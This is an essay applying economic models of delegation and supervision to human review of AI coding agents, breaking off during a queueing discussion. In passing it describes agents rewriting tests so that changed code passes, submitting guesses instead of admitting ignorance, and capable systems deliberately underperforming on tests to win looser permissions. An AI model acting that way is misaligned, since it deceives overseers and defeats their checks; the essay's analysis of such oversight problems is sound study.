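# Human review of AI coding agents and the economics of delegation and supervision

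## How people direct and review AI coding agents

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to take a programming task in ordinary language, edit a software project's files, run commands and tests, and submit the resulting change. The developer and blogger Willison (2026) defines coding agents by a loop in which the model writes code and other tools compile, run or test it. People who use coding agents write less code than they once did, and instead set tasks, choose among results and decide which changes enter the product. In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that AI generates and engineers approve 75% of the company's new code. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) cites this figure as a sign of how often a person's role is now to accept what a model has drafted.

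Organisational economists have studied a similar position for decades. A manager who cannot do all the work herself must decide what to delegate, how many subordinates to take on and how closely to check them. Economists have models of each choice and a good deal of evidence on how human supervisors behave. Whether any of this applies to coding agents depends on how software teams accept changes.

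### How a change reaches users

Programmers keep a project's files in a repository, a store that records every version. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), an economic study of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, describes how a change is usually made. The process starts with an issue, a written description of a bug or a wanted feature. A developer takes on the issue and works on a branch, a separate line of development where unfinished work doesn't disturb anyone else. She periodically records a group of related edits as a commit, with a short description, and can reverse it later. When the work is complete, she opens a pull request, a proposal to add her commits to the project's main branch.

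In the code review that follows, colleagues read the diff, which shows the lines that the change adds and deletes, and they ask questions or request modifications. Once they are satisfied, someone merges the pull request, and the change becomes part of the main branch. A release packages the code for people to use, with a version number and a list of changes. Most teams also have a continuous integration (CI) service, which automatically builds and tests the program whenever someone proposes a change. A team can set up its repository to block merging until these checks pass and a reviewer approves.

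For a long time, code review kept pace with code writing without anyone planning it. As Osmani points out in *Agentic Code Review* (2026), a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior colleague could write it. Within a few years, coding agents have come to write code faster than a senior engineer can read it.

The first widely used AI coding tool, GitHub Copilot, came out in June 2022 and worked as an autocomplete, suggesting the next lines as the developer typed. Interactive coding agents appeared in early 2025. A developer describes a task, and the agent edits several files and runs tests while she watches and approves the edits. Autonomous coding agents, such as the one GitHub introduced in May 2025, work without the developer watching. She assigns the agent an issue as she would to a colleague. It then starts a virtual machine in the cloud, finds and edits the relevant code,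 runs the tests, puts its commits in a draft pull request and notifies her when it has finished. Products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work in both ways, so the two kinds of agent now differ more in the size of the task and how closely the developer supervises it than in the technology. Demirer and colleagues find that each generation of tools increased the amount of code far more than the number of releases.

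By late 2026, the strongest AI models can complete tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This is the main result of the latest measurements from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) and reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The same models still fall short of people on work that calls for judgment and has no checkable answer. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result from the research institute Epoch AI, where six models attempted tasks from the institute's own work and none met its standard for an employee. A coding agent can therefore give its supervisor a week's work to review at once, and it is weakest where automatic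 tests help least.

### One task through a curator workflow

In a curator workflow, a person writes little code but sets tasks for coding agents, selects among their outputs and decides what to accept. The word "curator" comes from practitioners. In *From coder to curator* (2026), the programmer André Medeiros, who publishes as Staltz, wrote of his side projects, "The AI does the building. I am the curator."

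Suppose an engineer at an online shop wants a coding agent to let customers download their past orders as a spreadsheet. She must first decide whether the file should include refunds, or gifts that someone else paid for. The agent will infer whatever she doesn't specify. Harjot Gill, who runs the AI review vendor CodeRabbit, says in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) that product managers used to filter requests before anyone wrote code, because engineers' time was expensive, but that this no longer happens. Gill has a commercial interest in this claim, since his company sells code review, the check that remains, but misunderstood requests do seem to be a common problem. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, those who interrupted a coding agent were mostly correcting a misunderstood task rather than stopping a risky action.

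Many coding agents can write a plan before they edit anything, and some tools make this a formal procedure. GitHub Spec Kit and Kiro produce a specification, then a technical plan, then a list of tasks, and the developer reviews each document before the tool generates the next. A plan is much shorter than a diff, and a bad approach is easier to correct at this stage. If the plan for the spreadsheet gathers orders by email address, the engineer can point out that two customers sometimes share one. However, her approval does not ensure that the plan is good or that the agent will follow it. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning with coding agents, cites an analysis of 16,991 coding-agent runs in which good plans helped to resolve issues, poor plans did worse than no plan, and agents frequently departed from their plans. Some developers still rely almost entirely on plans. Osmani describes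 Kun Chen, who works alone, ships around 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reading code. Chen writes detailed plans, has an automated gate check the results, and steps in when an agent gets stuck. Osmani doubts that this method would work in a company with a large team and a ten-year-old system to protect, neither of which Chen has.

The engineer can also have coding agents do the task several times and keep the best attempt. Extra attempts are cheap with agents, whereas few managers would pay three employees to write the same feature and then discard two versions. Medeiros advises developers to get comfortable with closing AI pull requests. How well the engineer chooses depends on how well she can tell the attempts apart. If they all pass the tests and she has checked nothing else, she is choosing at random or by which one looks tidiest.

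Willison wrote in August 2026 that the key skill is to instruct coding agents confidently and then verify their changes confidently, and that reading every line is only one way to verify them. The reviewer in the example might download a few files from a test account and read closely only the code that decides whose orders go into the file, since an error there would expose one customer's purchases to another. Osmani recommends reading changes to the tests first. A coding agent sometimes changes what the program does and then rewrites the test to match, so a passing test doesn't show that the program still does what it should. He also says such reading is slow because a human author has weighed alternatives and can discuss them, whereas a coding agent's reasoning usually disappears once the diff exists, and the reviewer has to work out the purpose of the change herself.

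Last, she merges the pull request, sends it back or closes it. By then it may have been through several rounds without her. On the team that develops Claude Code, a coding agent commonly follows up on failed checks, reviewers' comments and conflicts with other people's changes, according to Osmani (2026) in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*. The decision to merge still matters because it settles who is responsible for the result. Nobody can hold a model responsible, so in Osmani's view whoever merges a change owns it. It is also the easiest decision to make badly. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* opens by suggesting that the reader has probably already approved an agent's pull request because the tests passed and the code looked clean. Rubber-stamping, or approving work without learning enough to tell whether it is good, looks the same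 from the outside as careful approval.

A large team may turn some of these decisions into rules. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes the review of a typical change at Anthropic. Before the pull request exists, Claude runs the tests and a second coding agent reviews the diff without seeing the first agent's session history. Then a group of AI reviewers looks for bugs, with others voting on each finding, and a separate pass looks for security problems. A classifier estimates the change's risk and requires zero, one or two human approvals, though some parts of the code always need human approval. After the merge, employees use the new version first, and the team can switch a feature off or reverse the change. No engineer has to decide anything about an individual change in the lowest tier, because people decided earlier which changes the classifier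 may let through.

### Who supervises whom

Economic models of supervision usually have three parties: a principal, a subordinate and a supervisor. The subordinate does the work for the principal, who bears the result, and the supervisor checks the work on the principal's behalf. (Economists call the subordinate the "agent", which is easy to confuse with a coding agent.) Software teams fit this scheme in two ways.

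In the first arrangement, which is the one behind Pichai's figure, the company is the principal, the engineer is the supervisor and the coding agent is the subordinate. The engineer's own interests matter here because careful review takes her time and effort, while the company and its customers bear most of the loss when a bad change gets through. The usual controls also have a gap. Commits name an author and reviews name a colleague because, as *Agentic process evidence* notes, both customs developed around people who would still be there later to answer questions. Once a coding agent's session ends, only the person who approved the change is left to answer them.

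In the second arrangement, the engineer is the principal. She wants working software, a coding agent writes it, and an AI reviewer checks it for her. The reviewer may be another model or another session of the same one. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) documents an extreme case in which a woman without formal training in software engineering used a coding agent as the main developer of a healthcare platform that she could not have built alone. She delegated the review as well. Professionals also delegate review. Kerner reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said that their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit sponsored the survey and has an interest in a high number.

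AI reviewers vary in how much power they have. Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes a product that posts its findings as comments and neither approves nor blocks a pull request, so it only advises the human who decides. On the Claude Code team, an unresolved finding blocks the merge. *The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes that sign-off by AI reviewers replace human approval except for high-risk changes, novel architecture and regulated code. Human and AI supervision are often combined. An engineer who supervises agents for her employer may rely on an AI reviewer to supervise them for her, in which case the company also depends indirectly on the AI reviewer.

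### When a review is a check

Osmani, Lunt and Wang name two purposes of code review: finding problems before release and spreading knowledge of the code through the team. The economics of supervision mainly concerns the first. For that purpose, review is meaningful when the reviewer rejects bad changes much more often than good ones. A bad change is one the principal would refuse if they knew everything about it, whether because it contains a bug or because nobody needed it.

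Suppose two reviewers each review the same 100 pull requests, 20 of which are bad. The first rejects 80% of the bad changes and 10% of the good ones, while the second rejects 10% of each.

| | Rejects 80% of bad, 10% of good | Rejects 10% of both |
|---|---|---|
| Bad changes rejected (of 20) | 16 | 2 |
| Good changes rejected (of 80) | 8 | 8 |
| Changes merged | 76 | 90 |
| Share of merged changes that are bad | 5% | 20% |

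The first reviewer cuts the share of bad changes from 20% to about 5%. The second rejects ten changes but leaves the share at 20%, so her review works no better than rejecting one change in ten at random.

An observer cannot tell from the number of rejections which kind of reviewer a team has, and the difference becomes harder to detect as coding agents improve. If only 2 changes in 100 are bad, the first reviewer rejects between 11 and 12 on average and the second rejects 10. To tell the two apart, an observer would need to know which changes were bad. About six in seven of the first reviewer's rejections would be of good changes, so even competent review begins to look like a nuisance.

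The other difficulty is that agents can produce more work than people can review. In Demirer and colleagues' model, a stage at which AI produces the work and a person reviews it contributes min(*a*, *φh*), where *a* is the amount the AI produces, *h* is the time spent on review and *φ* is the amount of work a person can review per unit of time. If an engineer can properly check four pull requests an hour and has five hours, the stage yields 20, whether coding agents open 20 or 200. The model gives unreviewed work no value, so the other 180 add nothing, but in a real repository somebody can merge them unread. Suppose that 40 of the 200 are bad, and that the first reviewer from the table checks a random 20 with her usual care and approves the rest. She will catch about three bad changes, and 19% of what the team merges will be bad, compared with 20% without review.

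The number of changes entering Anthropic's main repository each day rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, while human reading speed did not change. Under what conditions does review stay meaningful as output grows?

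## When a superior checks work and when she approves it unread

An engineer who merges a coding agent's pull request makes the final decision, but she may have had little influence on the code. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors, but the top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but she has little reason to if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things.

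AI systems can gain real authority in the same way. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that a system can gain it by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, while managers keep formal sign-off. An engineer who picks the best of a coding agent's three attempts is in the same position as those managers if she has no idea what a fourth might look like. Aghion and Tirole's model shows how much a superior will check in such a situation, which is a first step towards answering whether review stays meaningful as output grows.

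### The model

A principal hires a subordinate to find and carry out a project. There are at least three possible projects, and at first neither party can tell them apart. Each project gives the principal a profit and the subordinate a private benefit, such as experience, a chance to show his ability or an easier job. Doing nothing gives both of them zero. For each party, at least one project is so harmful that doing nothing is better than choosing blindly.

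The principal's favourite project earns her *B*, and the subordinate's favourite gives him *b*. If his favourite goes ahead, she can expect a profit of *αB*, where *α* is the congruence between them, a number above 0 and at most 1. If hers goes ahead, he can expect *βb*. In the simplest version, only two projects are worth considering. One earns the principal *B* and the other nothing, and *α* is the probability that both parties prefer the same one.

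The subordinate chooses how hard to investigate, which gives him a probability *e* of learning what every project is worth; otherwise he learns nothing. The principal likewise chooses her probability *E* of becoming informed, at a cost *g*(*E*) that rises more and more steeply. In the basic model the subordinate doesn't respond to money, so he works only for his private benefit.

Events take place in this order:

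1. The principal decides which of them will have formal authority.
2. Both investigate privately.
3. The party without authority reports as much of what he or she has learned as he or she likes.
4. The party with authority picks a project, or none.

Suppose that the principal keeps formal authority. With probability *E* she is informed and picks her own favourite, whatever the subordinate recommends. If she is uninformed and he is informed, he recommends his favourite, and she approves it because *αB* is better than nothing. If neither is informed, he admits it and nothing happens. With *c*(*e*) as the cost of the subordinate's effort, the payoffs are:

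- Principal: *u* = *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)
- Subordinate: *v* = *Eβb* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *c*(*e*)

The middle term of the principal's payoff is her profit from rubber-stamping. In this model she rubber-stamps whenever she has failed to learn anything herself, which is the right choice given what she knows.

### Why a better subordinate gets less checking

When the principal becomes informed, she gains *B* but gives up the *eαB* that she could have expected from approving unread. Becoming informed is therefore worth *B*(1 − *eα*) to her, and she raises *E* until a little more checking would cost as much as it brings in:

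*B*(1 − *eα*) = *g*′(*E*)

Here *g*′(*E*) is the cost of a small increase in *E*. The principal checks less when the subordinate is more capable (higher *e*) or more congruent (higher *α*), because either makes the left-hand side smaller. She checks more when more is at stake (higher *B*), because *B* multiplies the whole left-hand side.

For example, let *B* = 1, *g*(*E*) = *E*²/2 and *e* = 0.9. Then *g*′(*E*) = *E*, and the condition becomes *E* = 1 − 0.9*α*. A proposal is unwanted if the subordinate prefers it but an informed principal would have chosen something else. The chance that a task ends with an unwanted proposal being approved is (1 − *E*)*e*(1 − *α*).

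| Congruence *α* | Her chance of being informed, *E* | Unwanted proposals per task | Unwanted proposals that pass, per task | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.203 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.073 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.109 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.90 |

As congruence rises, the principal checks less, fewer unwanted proposals pass, and she is better off. But her checking also stops a smaller share of unwanted proposals, falling from 55% when *α* is 0.5 to 11% when *α* is 0.99. At 0.99, the quality of what she approves depends almost entirely on the subordinate.

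The example also shows how much better coding agents would have to become to offset a larger volume of work. About 7.3 of 100 tasks end with an unwanted change at *α* = 0.9, compared with about 8.0 of 1,000 tasks at *α* = 0.99. Output can therefore grow tenfold with about the same number of unwanted changes if the share of unwanted proposals falls to a tenth of its earlier level. The principal still has more work to do, since she becomes informed about 109 tasks instead of 19.

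In the simple version of the model, an unwanted project earns the principal nothing, but a bad change to a payment system can cost far more than a good one earns. If each unwanted change costs her *L*, the condition becomes *B*(1 − *eα*) + *e*(1 − *α*)*L* = *g*′(*E*). When *α* = 0.99, she raises *E* from 0.109 to about 0.2 if *L* = 10 and to about 0.56 if *L* = 50. If *L* is above 99, she refuses anything she hasn't investigated, even though 99 in 100 proposals are good. This supports the Claude Code team's practice of requiring more human approvals for riskier changes. It also means that a team's average error rate is a poor guide to which changes it can approve unread.

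### Overload, urgency and reputation

So far the principal's cost of effort on each task has not depended on her effort on the others. Aghion and Tirole also consider a principal who has *m* identical subordinates and whose cost depends on her total effort, so the condition becomes *B*(1 − *eα*) = *g*′(*mE*). In the example, if ten proposals arrive instead of one and *α* stays at 0.9, *E* falls from 0.19 to 0.019, and the expected number of unwanted changes rises twelvefold, from 0.073 to 0.88. If *α* also rises to 0.99, the expected number is 0.089, only about a fifth more than with one proposal and *α* at 0.9. These figures assume that she spreads her attention evenly, but there are also equilibria in which she watches some subordinates closely and ignores the others.

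Aghion and Tirole call a firm overloaded if one more subordinate would lower its profit, assuming everyone's behaviour stayed the same. They find that the best size for a firm always involves overload. A subordinate whose superior is too busy to interfere can expect his proposals to go through, so he puts more effort into finding good ones. The superior would do even better to keep fewer subordinates and promise not to use the spare time to interfere, but they wouldn't believe her. They are more likely to believe she won't interfere if she has too much to do.

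Urgency makes the principal more likely to approve work unread. Suppose she starts investigating only when a proposal arrives, each hour of delay costs her an hour's profit, and the project becomes obsolete after *T* hours. If she discovers the answer at an initial rate of *h* per hour, and interest is negligible, she approves without looking whenever *α*/(1 − *α*) is at least *hT*. With *h* = 1, she approves unread any project that will last up to 9 hours if *α* is 0.9, and up to 99 hours if *α* is 0.99.

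Most changes to software stay in use for much longer than that, so by this measure a reviewer has time to read them. An urgent fix for a security flaw is different, because each hour of delay leaves the flaw open to attack. Aghion and Tirole also observe that company directors and outside thesis examiners who wait for the finished document usually have to accept it. An engineer who first thinks about a task when the diff arrives has the same problem, which is one reason to review a coding agent's plan before it writes the code.

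A superior can also choose to interfere less than she could. In the paper's section on reputation, she deals with a series of subordinates and wants each to show initiative. She overrules them only when a proposal would cause her a real loss, and so becomes known for leaving small matters alone. This differs from rubber-stamping because she knows she would have preferred something else and approves the proposal anyway. In a single encounter, nobody would believe a promise to hold back, since an informed superior would always choose her own favourite.

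### Limiting what a subordinate may do

A superior can also control a subordinate by limiting his choices in advance instead of reviewing them. In a problem that the economist Bengt Holmström posed in 1977, the principal fixes a set of permitted decisions, and a better-informed but biased subordinate chooses freely among them. As *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) explains, the principal has to leave the subordinate some discretion to benefit from what he knows, but the subordinate uses that discretion partly for his own ends.

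Suppose a job needs between $0 and $100 of cloud computing, with every amount equally likely. The subordinate knows the right amount but always wants to spend $25 more, and the principal's loss is the square of the difference between the right amount and the amount spent. If she fixes the budget at $50 without asking him, her average loss is 833. If she lets him choose, it is 625. The best rule lets him choose any amount up to $75, which reduces the loss to 417. The cap takes effect only when the job needs more than $50, and such jobs need $75 on average.

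In this example the best cap is $100 minus the bias, so a more biased subordinate gets less discretion. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that a simple range like this is the best set of permitted decisions when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. Otherwise, a different set may be better.

Companies restrict coding agents in a similar way. A sandbox limits the files, commands and network addresses a program can reach, and many tools let the user specify which actions need permission. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply Holmström's problem to AI systems and interpret the cap as a limit on spending, tool use or what the system may authorise. They also consider a principal who doesn't know the bias. If the bias in the example is equally likely to be $0 or $50, the average is still $25, but the best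 single cap falls to about $65 because large biases do disproportionate harm. Not knowing how far to trust a coding agent is therefore a reason to give it narrower permissions.

A spending cap rules out the worst decisions because overspending gets worse as the amount grows. Changes to code can't be ranked this way, so limiting which files a coding agent may edit doesn't rule out the worst changes. In the online shop example, the agent might edit only permitted files and still cause one customer's purchases to be sent to another. A sandbox limits damage while the agent works, but the agent's code later runs outside the sandbox, with the shop's own permissions.

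The principal can also hand over the decision entirely. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) compares delegating to a better-informed subordinate with asking for his advice and then deciding. Delegation is better as long as the conflict of interest isn't too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the spending example, letting the subordinate choose the amount is better than fixing the budget whenever his bias is below about $29, because the square of the bias is then smaller than the variance of the right amount.

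Bouvard, Jullien and Martimort (2025), in *Economics of Procurement and Organizational Design*, explain why advice from a biased subordinate works badly. The principal corrects for the bias, but the subordinate expects this and distorts his advice further, so it conveys less information than he has. Delegation avoids this problem because he has nothing to gain from misleading her. If she keeps a veto, he must again consider what she will accept, and the distortion returns. Dessein finds that a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

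The right to refuse a pull request is a veto, but Dessein's argument for surrendering a veto is weaker for software teams than it first appears, for two reasons. First, merging is a yes-or-no choice, and *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) finds that when an uninformed principal faces such a choice, advice and delegation give the same result if the subordinate's bias is small. Second, Dessein's argument requires a subordinate who adjusts his report to the reaction he expects, so it gives an engineer no reason to surrender her veto over a coding agent that would describe its change in the same way to any reader.

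Teams can also let a change through and keep the right to reverse it, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. The subordinate acts without prior approval, and the principal steps in afterwards only if the benefit of reversing the decision outweighs the drawbacks. This works well for software changes that are easy to reverse, as when the Claude Code team switches off a new feature, but badly for a change that deletes customers' records.

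### What changes when the subordinate is a coding agent

Much of Aghion and Tirole's paper concerns the subordinate's initiative. He chooses *e* so that (1 − *E*)*b* = *c*′(*e*), so he investigates less when the principal investigates more. The main advantage of giving him a free hand is that he investigates more, and the whole case for overload and for a reputation for restraint depends on this. This initiative has no clear counterpart in a coding agent. How thoroughly an agent investigates depends on the underlying model, its instructions and the computing time that someone pays for, and an engineer can increase all of these without giving up any authority. Unless coding agents work better when they expect less review, an overloaded engineer checks less without getting better work in return.

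Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the model to a company that has both an employee and an AI system. The system investigates at no extra cost, while the employee has to make an effort. As the system improves, the employee has less reason to investigate and may "fall asleep at the wheel". The company could therefore earn less with a fairly good system than with none. In one version of their example, where the employee wants exactly what the company wants, the company earns 1 without AI, 0.75 with a system that finds the answer half the time, and 0.91 with one that finds it nine times in ten.

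The falling values of *E* are more worrying when the reviewer is an employee. When the principal in Aghion and Tirole's model checks less, she benefits, because she bears both the effort of checking and the result. An engineer who reviews for her employer bears all the effort but perhaps a tenth of the result. In the example with *α* = 0.9, she would choose an *E* of 0.019, although 0.19 would be best for her and her employer together.

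The assumption that matters most for the numbers is that an uninformed subordinate says so. He does this in the model because a blind choice could hurt him badly. Nothing comparable restrains a coding agent, which tends to fill gaps in a task with guesses and submit a change anyway. Suppose that in the tenth of cases where it has learned nothing, it submits something plausible and worthless. The principal's payoff and her choice of *E* stay the same, because a worthless change earns her the same as no change. But the chance that an unwanted change passes becomes (1 − *E*)(1 − *eα*):

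| Congruence *α* | Passes if an uninformed subordinate admits it | Passes if he submits something anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.203 | 0.248 |
| 0.9 | 0.073 | 0.154 |
| 0.99 | 0.008 | 0.097 |

At *α* = 0.99, there are twelve times as many unwanted changes as before. With ten times the output at *α* = 0.99, more than six times as many unwanted changes now get through as with the original output at *α* = 0.9, so the reassuring result of the earlier example no longer holds. Once a coding agent's intentions are nearly always right, most of the remaining harm comes from cases where it didn't know what to do and went ahead anyway. An agent that reliably stopped to ask would reduce the need for review more than one with slightly better preferences.

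Aghion and Tirole also take congruence as given and known to both sides. They note that a principal could raise it by recruiting carefully, training new employees or restricting their actions, and an engineer can similarly choose another model or write better instructions. But she first has to know what *α* is, and she learns that only by reviewing. If she believes it is 0.99 when it is really 0.9, she will expect about 8 unwanted changes to pass in every 1,000 tasks and get about 80. She will also be slow to discover the error, because her confidence leads her to check so few changes. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of changes are unwanted, she would need to check about 300 without finding one. If she checks 11% of changes, she will have received more than 2,700 by then, and the company may have switched models.

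One response, proposed in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026), is to continually adjust an AI system's authority as evidence about the system accumulates. This requires someone to keep checking its work even when a check hardly seems worthwhile under the model's condition, because the condition omits a second benefit of checking, which is that it improves later decisions about how much to check.

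The evidence may also mislead a superior. Bergemann and colleagues consider a principal who tests a system before setting its permissions. The system can hide abilities but can't fake ones it lacks. If more capable systems are less biased, the tests work as well as full knowledge would. If they are more biased, the tests are useless, because a capable system can deliberately do badly to get the looser limits meant for a weaker one.

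### What passing tests prove

An engineer who hasn't read a change often relies on its tests. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the other party can verify instantly and without effort, from soft information, which amounts to a suggestion. The difference doesn't affect most of their results, because an uninformed principal approves the proposal either way. It matters when one of the projects would lose her money. With hard information, she can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate shows her evidence that rules that project out, without doing her own investigation.

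A repository that blocks merging until the tests pass works on this principle. When the team's own CI service runs the tests, the result is hard information that this version of the code passed them. It is hard information about the value of the change only to the extent that the tests cover what the principal cares about. For the spreadsheet of past orders, a test can establish that one customer's file never contains another's purchases, provided someone has written that test, but it can't establish whether customers wanted refunds in the file.

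It also matters who wrote the tests. A test that existed before the task and that the coding agent can't edit provides some of the hardest evidence available in software. If the agent wrote or altered the test, the result is soft information until the engineer has read the test. Even tests the agent can't edit lose some of their value when it works towards passing them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that when a system's ability to optimise a measure grows faster than human oversight, the measure becomes a target and the thing it was meant to track gets worse.

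*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets a stricter standard for human approval in research, which also applies to code. Approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation. An engineer who sees that tests passed but can't tell what they cover has no basis for overriding the recommendation, even if she has the power to. She can create that basis before the coding agent starts by writing down a few results that would make her reject the change and having tests for them that the agent can't modify.

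## How many subordinates one person can supervise

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who takes on more subordinates learns less about each one's proposals. Other economists have studied whether this limits the size of an organisation, and how many people one manager has time to supervise.

### What limits a hierarchy

Oliver Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) assumes that a manager can direct only a limited number of people. A firm that grows past that limit needs a second layer of managers, then a third, and each layer lengthens the chain that instructions and reports must travel. Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. After eighteen people had each redrawn the previous person's sketch, an owl had become a recognisable cat.

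*The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) restates Williamson's model. Let *q* be the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out, and *n* the number of subordinates per superior (the span of control). A firm with *k* levels has *n*ᵏ⁻¹ production workers, but its useful output is proportional to (*qn*)ᵏ⁻¹, because each level loses part of what those at the top intended. Adding a level multiplies the wage bill by roughly *n* but useful output by only *qn*, so beyond some number of levels the firm earns less by growing.

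For example, suppose the span is 10, a worker who did exactly what the head of the firm wanted would bring in twice his wage, and each manager earns one and a half times as much as her direct subordinates. If *q* is 0.9, profit is highest with five levels and 10,000 production workers. Adding a sixth level cuts profit by about two thirds, and adding a seventh causes a loss. If *q* is 0.8, profit is highest with three levels and 100 production workers.

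Williamson's loss occurs even if everyone wants the same thing, so it can also affect coding agents. An engineer adds a level when she gives a task to a coding agent that divides it among other agents. Software can copy text exactly, unlike Bartlett's subjects, but the coordinating agent writes new instructions for the other agents and summarizes their work for her, and either the instructions or the summary can omit a detail that mattered.

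*Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (Calvo and Wellisz, 1978) studies effort instead of communication and reaches a different conclusion. In a simple version of the model, an employee either works or shirks, and his supervisor checks one of her *n* subordinates at random. He loses his wage if she catches him shirking. If working costs him *g* in effort, he works as long as his wage is at least *gn*. With a wider span, the firm checks each employee less often and has to pay him more, but everyone still works, so the firm loses no control between levels.

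Suppose that a worker produces 8 and his effort costs him 1. The best span is 4, the wage is 4, and the team brings in 16 after the workers' wages. One level up, where each supervisor's team is worth 16, the best span is 8 and the result is 64. Every additional level pays, so the firm has no best size. (If a worker produced less than four times the cost of his effort, even the first supervisor wouldn't be worth having.)

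Calvo and Wellisz find that loss of control may still limit the firm's size if employees know when someone is monitoring them, since they can then work at those times and shirk at others.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject the no-limit result. They say it needs strong additional assumptions, and they cite a 1981 paper by Camacho and White as a mathematical refutation. The two models also differ in what gets lost, which is effort in the no-limit model and the meaning of instructions in Williamson's. Random checks and a good wage can make an employee work harder, but they don't help him understand a garbled instruction. A coding agent has no wage to lose and can easily misunderstand a task, so Williamson's problem is closer to the one software teams have.

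Control can also get worse over time. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn simulate a superior who needs information from her subordinate both to give good orders and to know what to ask him next. Poor questions bring back poor information, which leads to worse questions. In eight of ten runs, each covering 100 decision periods, control suddenly collapsed and did not recover. The collapse appeared only once they assumed that the quality of the answers falls more than proportionally with the quality of the questions, so the simulation illustrates a possible breakdown but doesn't show how likely it is. An engineer who has stopped reading a codebase could have the same problem, because she no longer knows enough to ask a coding agent the right questions about its work.

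### Review by exception

Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) gives a formula for the span of control. Each worker faces a problem whose difficulty nobody knows in advance. A worker with knowledge *z* can solve every problem up to difficulty *z*, which is a share *F*(*z*) of all problems. He takes harder problems to his manager, who spends a fraction *h* of her working time on each. If she knows the answer, she tells him and he produces one unit of output; otherwise he produces nothing.

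A manager with *n* workers receives *n*(1 − *F*(*z*)) questions in each period, which take up *nh*(1 − *F*(*z*)) of her time. Her time runs out when this equals 1, so her span is:

*n* = 1/(*h*(1 − *F*(*z*)))

If answering a question takes a tenth of a supervisor's time and workers can solve 80% of problems on their own, she can support 50 of them. If they can solve 90%, she can support 100. Suppose she can solve 98% of problems. Working alone, she would produce 0.98 units, but by helping 50 workers who can solve 80%, she raises their output from 40 units to 49.

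Knowledge is expensive to acquire, so the firm does best with many workers who can handle common problems and a few managers who can handle rare ones. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) quotes Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, describing this kind of management job in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

The formula counts only the problems that workers bring to the manager. This is enough in Garicano's model because a worker always recognises a problem he can't solve and asks for help, so he never hands in a wrong answer that he believes is right. Some programming failures are equally obvious. If the code doesn't compile, a coding agent that tries to build it will find out. But if the agent has misunderstood what the customer wanted, the program may compile and pass its tests with no sign that anything is wrong.

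A reviewer can supervise many more coding agents if they reliably flag the work that needs her attention. Suppose she has 360 minutes a day for review, each pull request takes 30 minutes to review, and each agent submits 8 a day. If only a tenth need her attention and the agents flag exactly those, each agent takes up 24 minutes of her day, so she can supervise 15 agents. If faulty work can arrive without a flag, she has to read everything. Each agent then takes up 240 minutes, so she can supervise only 1.5.

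Suppose instead that a tenth of pull requests are faulty and the coding agents flag only some of them. The reviewer reads the flagged ones, merges the rest unread, and takes on more agents until her day is full.

| Share of faulty pull requests flagged | Coding agents supervised | Faulty pull requests merged unread each day |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 | 0 |
| 50% | 30 | 12 |
| 25% | 60 | 36 |

The fewer faults the agents flag, the more agents the engineer appears able to supervise. A company that judged its tools by how many agents each engineer could run would therefore favour the tools that miss the most faults. False alarms reduce the number of agents she can supervise. If the agents flag every faulty pull request and also a tenth of the good ones, that number falls from 15 to about 8, but she still reads every faulty pull request.

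Even with perfect flags, 15 is probably too high for a curator workflow. Garicano's workers encounter problems without the manager's help, whereas an engineer has to write the tasks for her coding agents. If she spends 10 of the same 360 minutes specifying each task, her span falls to about 3.5. The pull requests an agent flags are also likely to be the hard ones, and may take longer than average to review.

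### Waiting for review

A span of 15 also leaves no slack. Fifteen coding agents produce an average of 12 flagged pull requests a day, which is all the reviewer can handle, and the requests won't arrive at even intervals. In M/M/1, the simplest model of a queue with random arrivals, one server (here the reviewer) handles pull requests that arrive at random, independently of one another, and the time each review takes varies randomly around its average. If an average of *λ* pull requests arrive each day and she can review an average of *μ*, the average time from submission to the end of the review is 1/(*μ* − *λ*) days.

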